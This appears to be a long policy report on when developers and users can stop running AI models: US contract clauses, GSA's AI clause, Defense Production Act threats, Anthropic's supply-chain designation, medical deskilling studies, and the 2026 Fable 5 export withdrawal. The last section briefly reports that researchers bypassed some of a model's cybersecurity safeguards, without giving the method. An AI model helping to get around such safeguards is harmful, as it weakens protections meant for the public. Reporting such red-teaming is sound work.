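If a developer withdrew its model from every customer at once, no hospital could be accused of stopping while its neighbours kept using it. But the developer may have promised those customers a working model. Breaking that promise is especially difficult when the customer is a government, which writes its own purchasing terms and can use statutes if those terms are not enough. The United States tried using both purchasing terms and statutes on AI developers in 2026.

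### Who may walk away from a federal contract

American federal agencies buy most commercial products under a standard clause, 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which lets an agency end a contract at any time for its own convenience. The agency pays for the share of the work the supplier has done and the reasonable costs of winding up, but not the profit the supplier expected from the rest. An agency that loses confidence in a model can therefore drop it without proving that anything is wrong.

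The supplier has no matching right. If it stops, the agency can terminate the contract for cause and claim damages, which usually include the extra cost of a replacement. Suppose a developer shuts down a model with six months left on a contract, for which the agency would have paid $5 million. If the cheapest suitable replacement costs $7 million, the developer would owe about $2 million. Contracting officers also report terminations for cause to a government database that other officers check before awarding new work. For a developer that hopes to sell to many agencies, a bad entry could cost far more than $2 million.

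Under the standard clause, the supplier must also keep performing until any dispute under the contract is resolved. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, has long had a similar rule for software licences. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the licence must pursue a legal claim and may not cut off access in the meantime. Such rules are sensible for disputes over invoices, but they could force a supplier to keep running a model for months during a dispute over whether it is dangerous.

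A supplier is not in default, however, if its failure to perform was beyond its reasonable control and not its fault, as with a flood, an epidemic or an act of the government itself. A fault in the developer's own model will rarely qualify, because the developer built and tested the model. A regulator's order to withdraw the model probably would, unless the developer's carelessness had led to the order. Much like the hospital, the developer is therefore safest when somebody else decides to withdraw the model.

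Companies that resell another firm's model have a harder time getting excused for failing to deliver. Under the default clause for many larger, non-commercial purchases, a subcontractor's failure excuses the main contractor only if neither was at fault and the contractor could not have bought the same thing elsewhere in time. If a developer withdraws a faulty model, the reseller is therefore expected to switch to a rival model if one is available in time.

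General contract law adds other defences. Courts do not award damages against a company for refusing to do something illegal, so a statute that banned the model would end the duty to supply it. A supplier can also argue that performance has become impracticable because of an event both sides had assumed would not happen, but judges seldom accept this. The discovery that a model can help someone build a weapon might qualify, though the government would reply that everybody who buys an AI model knows it may have undiscovered abilities.

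The developer could also cite its own warranty. Under the standard commercial terms, suppliers promise that their product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, and a model with a serious fault may not be. This is a better argument for replacing the model than for turning it off, since the supplier still has to deliver a product.

In practice, the developer would do best to tell the agency about the fault and ask to stop running the model. If the agency agrees, stopping does not breach the contract. The case is harder if the agency still wants the model after hearing the warning.

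Even then, the usual remedy is money. A judge can order a company to perform the contract if money would not be an adequate substitute, and an agency might argue that it wouldn't be if only one developer had a model cleared for the agency's secret networks. But the judge would also consider the public interest, as Judge Hood did when he refused to make Amgen supply a drug the company thought was harmful. These details may change because the Trump administration has proposed new rules on contract terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

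### Three versions of a clause for AI

In March 2026 GSA published draft clause 552.239-7001 for AI purchases. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic over how the military could use its Claude models.

GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence, free of royalties, to run the supplier's model for "any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The licence included the right to access the system. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

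Companies objected, and on 17 June GSA proposed a narrower version. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new licence, which was still "irrevocable" but "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The licence covered only the model's commercially available features. Venable's list of the rights in the June licence does not include the ban on refusals.

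GSA also reduced the supplier's liability when an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the clause's rules on truthful and neutral output. Under the March draft, the supplier would have owed the agency's reasonable costs of removing the model, without limit. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that under the June draft, the supplier would owe these costs only if it had received written notice of the problem and failed to fix it. The June draft also promised a cap but left the percentage blank. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell to the government, and its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) complained that bidders could not judge their risk if the contracting officer was to fill in the number later.

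Neither draft is the current text. GSA issued a final clause at the end of September, effective from 19 October, as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers could use the clause at once and could add it to existing contracts. It caps decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. The June draft had let the government suspend a model until the supplier fixed its performance, whereas now the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots such as Claude.)

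### Could a supplier have suspended an unsafe model?

Under the March draft, a supplier that turned off a hosted model mid-contract would probably have been in breach. The licence was irrevocable and included access, and the clause overrode the terms of service in which developers usually reserve the right to suspend customers. The draft gave only GSA a right to suspend.

The ban on refusals would have made it difficult even to restrict a model. Suppose a developer learned that its model gave useful advice on growing dangerous viruses, and added a filter to block such questions. The filter would look very much like a discretionary policy unless some law required it. The draft did not oblige a supplier to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that training produces. So the developer could have kept any refusals the model had learned in training, but perhaps not a filter added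 later. That would be unfortunate in an emergency, because adding a filter is much quicker than retraining.

However, the March draft also assumed that suppliers would retire models. Before "discontinuing or replacing" one, the supplier had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old model and its successor side by side, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Retiring a model was therefore not a breach in itself, as long as a successor took over. A developer could argue that a reasonable effort does not include running a dangerous model for another month. But if the successor had the same fault, the developer would have no safe replacement to offer.

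The last paragraph of the March draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to change several parts of the clause for a particular order, including the licence and the rules on replacing models. A supplier with enough bargaining power could have used this to negotiate a right to suspend, though a small supplier that needed the contract would have been less likely to get one.

The June draft would have made restrictions easier, but it too would not have given suppliers a right to suspend a model. A developer could have held the agency to the purposes in the contract. If the developer removed a dangerous feature for all its customers, it could also have argued that the feature was no longer commercially available, though the agency would answer that the contract had described the feature. The June draft required 30 days' written notice of any "planned material change", such as replacing a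 model. The notice rule might not have applied to an emergency shutdown, which is unlikely to count as planned, but the duty to deliver a working model would have.

The final clause keeps the overlap periods and the "reasonable efforts" standard, according to Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. It is also more lenient toward resellers. A contractor that loses a model because another company decides to retire it must give notice within five business days and do its best to provide a successor as soon as one is available. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, confirms that the clause still overrides any conflicting terms of service. Neither Zava nor Wiley describes a right for the supplier to suspend the model.

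The 25% cap gives a developer only limited protection. On the $10 million order above, it would limit the agency's costs of removing a model to $2.5 million. It does not clearly limit the separate claim for a more expensive replacement, which is the cost a developer would expect to face after a safety shutdown.

The clause also does little to ensure that an agency gets the warnings it would need to stop a model itself. When a supplier identifies a change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its output less truthful, it must report the change within seven days. This rule would cover the scarred-lung fault if an update had caused it. But a dangerous ability that researchers had just found, and that had been in the model all along, would not count as a change, so the agency might first learn of it from the news.

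### The threat to compel Anthropic

Statutes can make it a crime for a supplier to stop running a model, which contracts ordinarily do not. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defence.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. On 25 February, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the government could use the Act this way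 depended on exactly what it demanded.

The Act's main power has two parts. First, the president can require a company to fill defence orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute doubted it. Second, the president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so courts have had little chance to rule on its limits.

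A regulation lets companies reject an order for a service they do not perform, or from a buyer who will not meet their regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has argued that Congress would have needed to be clearer if it wanted companies to make products they do not normally supply, but some federal agencies have taken the opposite view.

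Much therefore depends on what counts as an existing product. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was certain to succeed, but that the broad wording on allocation somewhat favoured the government.

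Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have replied that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A New York magistrate judge rejected one of those requests, though the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute. Forced retraining might also have violated Anthropic's freedom of speech, if courts treat training choices as expression.

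### What the Act could do to a shutdown

Rozenshtein's distinction suggests that an order to keep a model running would be easier to defend than either of these demands, neither of which was about that. Suppose a developer finds that its model can help people make biological weapons and announces that it will shut the model down on Friday. On Thursday, the president orders the developer to keep serving the military. The developer already sells the model on its ordinary terms, so it could not easily call the model a new product.

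A developer would have a better argument against an order if it had already shut the model down for everybody, because it could then say that it no longer performed the service. The Commerce Department could still override that objection, and restarting a model takes far less work than retraining one. A developer that had only restricted the model to approved users would still be performing the service, so it could not make that argument. The Act therefore gives a developer that fears an order a reason to shut down suddenly and completely, even when a restriction would protect the public just as well and do less harm to users.

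The Act also protects companies from liability for damage that results from obeying an order, so a developer forced to run a faulty model would have less reason to fear lawsuits from people the model injured. The developer could face criminal penalties for refusing. Rozenshtein expected a company in that position to obey under protest and ask a court to block the order, which a court can sometimes do within days.

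The government may be able to get a company to comply without winning in court or even issuing an order. Baker observed that having the power available is sometimes enough. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic.

Any new order would depend on the Act still being in force. Rozenshtein noted that Congress had most recently extended it through September 2026.

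### When the power to change a model counts as a risk

Anthropic did not give in, and before the end of February Hegseth had stopped demanding its product and instead designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that the designation effectively bars defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Rozenshtein had already remarked that it was hard to reconcile calling a product a security risk with calling it so essential that the government must compel its supply.

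Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

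Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties filed a brief in support. They argued that the security rationale was a pretext because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. They also pointed out that Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over these designations, so the San Francisco ruling does not limit its decision. As of mid-November, the decision stood.

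The ruling does not require any developer to keep a model running. But the Pentagon was worried about the same ability that a developer needs to withdraw a model. If Anthropic can update, restrict or disable a model remotely, it could use that access to remove a dangerous fault or to disable the model during a military operation it disapproved of, and the Pentagon cannot know beforehand how Anthropic will use it.

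A developer that wants defence work could reassure the Pentagon by installing a copy of the model on military computers and giving up all access to it. The developer would then have no more control over that copy than over a model that anyone can download. If it later found a fault, it could only send a warning and hope the military turned the model off.

The case supports only narrow conclusions. Nearly every company that provides software over the internet can change it or cut customers off, but the Pentagon has not called them all security risks. It came to distrust this supplier because of the quarrel over autonomous weapons and surveillance. A ruling on federal purchasing also doesn't directly affect a developer that sells only to hospitals. Attitudes differ even within the government. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*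 that GSA expanded its own agreement with Anthropic in late October, offering federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase.

The effect on what developers say in public may matter more. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* raises the concern that the court's broad reading of the supply-chain statute will make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. A developer might then be slower to announce a dangerous fault in a model the military relied on, and hospitals using the same model would also hear about it later.

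### Federal agencies must also be ready to stop

The government's policy for its own civilian agencies is more balanced than its treatment of suppliers. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and operations, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 tells agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove obstacles to it, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

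M-25-21 also requires agencies to stop some uses of AI. It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and ensure that people can intervene. If a system does not meet these requirements and the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk, it must safely stop using the system.

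The memorandum presumes that AI used for medical diagnosis is high-impact. If the hospital in the chest-scan example were a federal veterans' hospital, the medical director could therefore cite a written duty to act on the audit. Pressure to adopt AI would not be a valid objection, because M-25-21 promotes AI in general and does not require any particular model. The director could restrict the model to clear lungs, or replace it, and still comply with the policy.

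An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of the memorandum's safeguards for a particular system if meeting it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. This exception is worrying because a waiver becomes easier to justify as the agency depends more on the model. A hospital that had lost its radiologists could ask for a waiver because it had nobody to take over from the model. The memorandum also does not apply to national security systems, which is where the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose.

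An agency can carry out these duties only if it knows how the model behaves, so GSA's drafts required suppliers to provide the information the agency needs for its impact assessment. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that many contractors resell models they did not build, and that developers do not share their test methods or the details of how the models work with these contractors. An agency with a duty to stop using an unsafe model might therefore be buying from a company that could not tell it whether the model was unsafe.

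M-25-22 makes leaving a supplier easier by telling agencies to guard against dependence on any one. GSA's March draft followed up by requiring suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats that another system could read. That helps an agency move its records to a rival model, but it does not help if the rival performs worse or has the same fault.

### Laws that slow or stop an exit

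Some industries already have laws that restrict when a supplier may stop supplying. These range from a duty to give notice to an order to continue. Legislators who wanted to keep AI models running might copy them.

Electricity law comes closest to banning withdrawal. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a power plant to operate during an emergency. In May 2025, just before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the secretary ordered it to stay open, and later renewed the order. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. The law also protects the owner from penalties for breaking those rules if obeying the order made that unavoidable.

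Section 202(c) covers electricity, not AI models. A similar law for AI could be more dangerous, because the Campbell plant's owner wanted to close an ageing plant, whereas a developer might be trying to stop an active danger. The repeated renewals show that a 90-day limit does not necessarily make an order temporary.

Section 214 of the Communications Act bars a telephone carrier from discontinuing service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission finds that this will not harm the public. The Commission considers, among other things, whether customers have an adequate alternative. The section does not cover AI developers, because an AI model is not a telephone service. If a similar procedure applied to AI models, a developer would have to keep a faulty model running while officials reviewed its application to withdraw it, unless they quickly authorised an emergency discontinuance,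 as section 214 allows the Commission to do.

For drugs and medical devices, the law mostly requires manufacturers to give warning before they stop production. Section 506C of the American drug statute requires makers of life-sustaining and certain other important drugs to notify the FDA at least six months before they permanently stop production, or as soon as practicable if that is not possible. Section 506J sets a similar requirement for devices that are critical during a public health emergency. The FDA can publicly name a company that fails to give notice, but neither section lets it order the company to keep producing.

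Section 506J could apply to an AI model if the model counts as a device and hospitals need it in an emergency. A program that guided ventilator settings during a pandemic might qualify. If the developer found a dangerous fault, it could withdraw the program the same day and notify the FDA as soon as practicable.

The European rule covers more AI products. Since January 2025, Regulation 2024/1860 has required a device manufacturer to give six months' notice before it interrupts or ends supply, if it can reasonably foresee that doing so could cause serious harm to patients or public health. The manufacturer must tell the authorities and the hospitals it supplies directly. The rule does not depend on an emergency, and software can be a medical device under European law, so the rule could cover the chest-scan model. The regulation excuses a manufacturer from the six-month period in exceptional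 circumstances. A newly discovered fault that injures patients ought to count, although the text does not mention such faults.

The six-month rule is harder to meet for a device built on another company's general-purpose model. Zava gives the example of an ordinary retirement in which Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November, 61 days later. A manufacturer whose device relied on that version would have had only that time to adapt the device to a new model and check that it was still safe. If it could not, it would have had to interrupt supply after giving hospitals only a third of the notice the regulation normally requires.

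## How does dependence on a model raise the cost of stopping?

A device manufacturer with 61 days to replace a retired model would struggle even if no contract or statute applied to it, because it built its product around that model and changing the model means changing the product. Hospitals, agencies and firms face similar difficulties the longer they use a model, and acting on a fault can be much harder in the third year than in the first.

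### Software built around one model

Applications send text or images to a model through an interface and get an answer back. Most suppliers' interfaces work similarly, so changing supplier can mean adjusting settings instead of rebuilding a system, as the trade site VKTR argues.

Engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit how one model behaves. Suppose a hospital's model summarises radiology reports and ends each summary with "urgent" or "routine", and another program sorts the summaries by that last word. A new model that adds a polite closing sentence would break the sorting, even if its summaries were better. Some firms also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and they have to repeat that training when they replace the model.

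In an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 70% of this group needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% said the change took almost no effort. In 45% of cases, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

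Withdrawing a model for safety reasons would probably go worse than these switches did. Most of these companies presumably chose when to switch and could keep the old model running while they tested the new one. A company that has just learned that its model is dangerous can't safely keep it running while testing a replacement, and it can't go back to the old model if the replacement performs poorly.

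### Approvals and habits

A hospital can switch a model off in an afternoon, but it can't replace it until someone has checked that the new model is safe for the job. In the National Health Service, that means working through the long list of compliance steps that Berz describes. These checks protect patients from a bad replacement, but they also lengthen the time patients spend without any model.

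The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports a survey of 1,000 executives. Of those who had switched AI suppliers or tried to in the past two years, 75% found it difficult. The reasons included moving data, validating the new model and meeting compliance requirements. IBM sells products meant to reduce this dependence, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

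Staff also adapt to a particular tool. After three years, a radiologist may know that the model often mistakes old rib fractures for tumours, and that its faint marks are usually worth checking again. A replacement model will make different mistakes. Until the radiologist learns them, the radiologist and the replacement may do worse together than the replacement's test results suggest.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

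If no replacement is ready, the hospital has to rely on its doctors' unaided skill. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken that skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists use a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, and AI software marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

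In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, a randomised trial switched the software on or off by date, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

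However, the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but more than a third of the records did not include the reason for the colonoscopy, so it is hard to know how similar the two groups were.

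The results with AI switched on also suggest that the patients had changed. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was less than they had found *without* it a few months earlier. If the software helps at all, either the patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists' skill had dropped by more than the software could make up for. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.)

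Detection fell by 12 points at the centre that had the highest rate beforehand, 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall in detection, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

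Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But three years of practice can improve a doctor's skill, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial that looks more like a withdrawal. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not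 significant after adjustment. The estimate for the experienced group is imprecise enough to be consistent with a true fall of about five percentage points.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the endoscopists in their own study had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that retires a model for good than for one that pauses it for a week, because the doctors might not recover their skills before the pause ends.

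None of this research establishes what happens after years of use, or to doctors who never learned to work without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies.

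Even a modest loss of skill would make withdrawing the model more harmful. At the hospital with 600 lung cancers a year, fully withdrawing the model would lead to 36 more missed cancers than keeping it for everyone if unaided radiologists missed 120, but 66 more if they missed 150.

### Too few people to take over

A hospital that relies on a model can lose the capacity to work without it, even if its doctors keep their skills. Suppose seven radiologists used to read 50 scans a day each, or 350 in all. With the model, each can read 70, so when two of them leave, the hospital doesn't replace them. If it then turns the model off, the remaining five can read only 250 scans a day. After a five-day week, 500 scans are waiting to be read. The radiologists could read faster, but they would probably miss more tumours, and new radiologists take years to train.

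This problem seems more likely to arise than deskilling, because it follows from the savings that led the hospital to buy the model. A hospital that kept all seven radiologists and had them read more carefully would not have this problem.

Executives say losing their AI suppliers would disrupt their businesses. In IBM's survey, 81% said a seven-day outage at their main supplier would have a severe or critical effect. In a survey the software company Zapier released through Business Wire in April 2026, only 6% of business leaders said they could stop using their main AI supplier without any disruption, and 47% said at least one key business function would break. Most respondents have probably not lived through such events, so their answers are guesses, and both companies sell products in this market.

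### When everyone needs a replacement at once

A fallback that works for one hospital may fail if all of its neighbours need it on the same day. A hospital might plan to hire temporary radiologists from an agency, or to send its scans to a rival model. If the developer withdraws the model everywhere, every hospital will ring the same agencies, and the rival's developer may not have enough computing power to serve them all.

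That is a realistic worry because so many organisations buy from the same few companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed chief information officers at large companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, the firm's report on the survey, says that 78% were using OpenAI's models in production and that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models.

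Concentration helps in an emergency because a single developer can reach most of the affected users with one warning or fix. But a developer or regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model when doing so will disrupt thousands of organisations at once.

### Are models easier to leave than clouds?

Cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and storage from a supplier, shows how strong lock-in can become. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. It attributed this to fees for moving data out, differences between suppliers' features and interfaces, and staff skills that don't transfer. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area.

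Companies change AI models much more readily than cloud providers. The 47% in Marshall's survey is far above the CMA's 1%, though the two figures count different things. Replacing the model in one application is a smaller job than moving to a new cloud provider. Using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that applications commonly use several models at once.

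Larger companies also tend to use more than one AI model or platform. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of the information officers in a16z's survey were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% a year earlier. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) found that only 27% of companies with 5,000 or more employees ran a single main AI platform, and 36% said they might replace a main platform within a year. Login records from more than 20,000 organisations, collected by the identity-management company Okta, show that most large customers use more than one platform.

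A company with three models may not be able to substitute one for another. It may use one for writing software, another for customer emails and a third for searching documents, without ever having tried any of them on another's job. In IBM's survey, the main reason for having several suppliers was that different parts of the organisation had made their own choices, and reducing risk came last. Companies also tend to add platforms without giving up the old ones. Over the past year, 44% of the largest companies in Morning Consult's survey added at least one, while 5% cut their number. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found older versions of models still in use alongside newer ones, although its data are only a snapshot and don't measure how quickly users move.

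Executives may also overestimate how fast they could switch AI suppliers. In Zapier's survey, 89% thought they could do it within four weeks. Of those who had attempted a migration, 58% said it had failed or had taken much more effort than they expected.

Switching is likely to get easier. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft agreed to remove exit fees for British customers who change cloud provider, and says that AI coding agents should reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree". These agents could also rewrite software built around a withdrawn model, unless they run on that model.

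On this evidence, common interfaces make models easier to replace than cloud services, especially for ordinary office work where a few bad answers do little harm. They help much less with reading chest scans. Connecting a new model is quick, but the hospital still has to validate it, retrain the radiologists and cover the weeks in between with its existing staff.

### How dependence changes the legal position

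When nearly every hospital uses a model, a patient's lawyer can present its use as customary. Courts give weight to custom because it usually reflects what many professionals think is best. But some hospitals may no longer trust the model and keep it only because they can't afford to stop using it. To a court, they would look the same as hospitals that chose it on its merits.

A hospital that has stopped using a model could answer the patient's lawyer with Hand's point that a whole trade can be wrong. In England, it could argue under *Bolitho* that other hospitals' reluctance to pay for a replacement is not a logical basis for using an unsafe model.

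A weak fallback is harder to dismiss, because it raises the benefit of using the model in Hand's formula. In the earlier example, using the model on scarred lungs cost $40 a scan but was worth only $20, because it lowered the chance of a missed tumour by 1 in 15,000. Now suppose the radiologists get out of practice, and their chance of missing a tumour rises by 1 in 10,000. The model then lowers the chance of a miss by 1 in 6,000, which is worth $50. Because this exceeds the $40 cost, using the model becomes a legal duty, even though the model has not improved.

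Clinical trials can mislead a court in the same way. Budzyń and colleagues note that a trial comparing AI with unaided doctors will overstate the AI's benefit if those doctors have already lost skill through using it. At the Polish centres, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the rate had been 28.4% before the centres introduced AI. A lawyer who showed the jury only the first two figures would have a strong case for keeping the software on.

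Lost skill could even change which patients can prove causation, shifting the legal risk from keeping the faulty model to turning it off. When radiologists working alone missed one cancer in five, the patients with better claims were those with scarred lungs who were harmed because the hospital kept the model on. If radiologists now miss one in four, they would catch only 15 of the 30 cancers that the model misses in scarred lungs. That is no longer more than half, so these patients can no longer show that keeping the model probably caused their missed diagnosis. If the hospital withdraws the model fully, its radiologists would miss 135 cancers in clear lungs, of which the model would have caught 81, or 60%. Those patients could now show that the withdrawal probably caused their missed diagnosis.

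A court could avoid this result by asking what a properly practised radiologist would have caught. That would treat the loss of skill as the hospital's fault, and a patient could make the same argument about the two radiologists the hospital never replaced. But the hospital may have made those choices years before anyone knew of a flaw in the model, and if neighbouring hospitals all made the same ones, it could say it only followed custom. The patient's claim would be much easier to make if a rule had required the hospital to keep enough trained people to read the scans without the model.

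## What happened when AI models in wide use were withdrawn?

In 2026 the US government twice made people stop using Anthropic's AI models. In June an export order led Anthropic to cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within hours, and the company restored access 19 days later. In the other case, the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems. The two cases give some idea of how hard it is to stop using a model once people rely on it.

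### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

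The order came on Friday 12 June in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered the company's foreign employees, because American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

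American users also lost access, although the order did not mention them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The restriction became a full withdrawal because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. If it had already had a verified list of American customers, it might have been able to keep serving them. Two weeks later, the government let it do something similar by restoring Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

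Lutnick's letter gave the government's main reason. It warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, which saw a copy. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the newspaper Dawn reported that a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

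Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It had seen a demonstration of the bypass, which turned up only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of the most advanced models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it used a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

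Anthropic later tested at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could match the most advanced result the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little about the reported bypass, since anyone could have got the same help from a model that was still running. But this doesn't fully address Lutnick's concern about who could get access to the models. A foreign intelligence service might want Anthropic's strongest model for purposes unrelated to the bypass.

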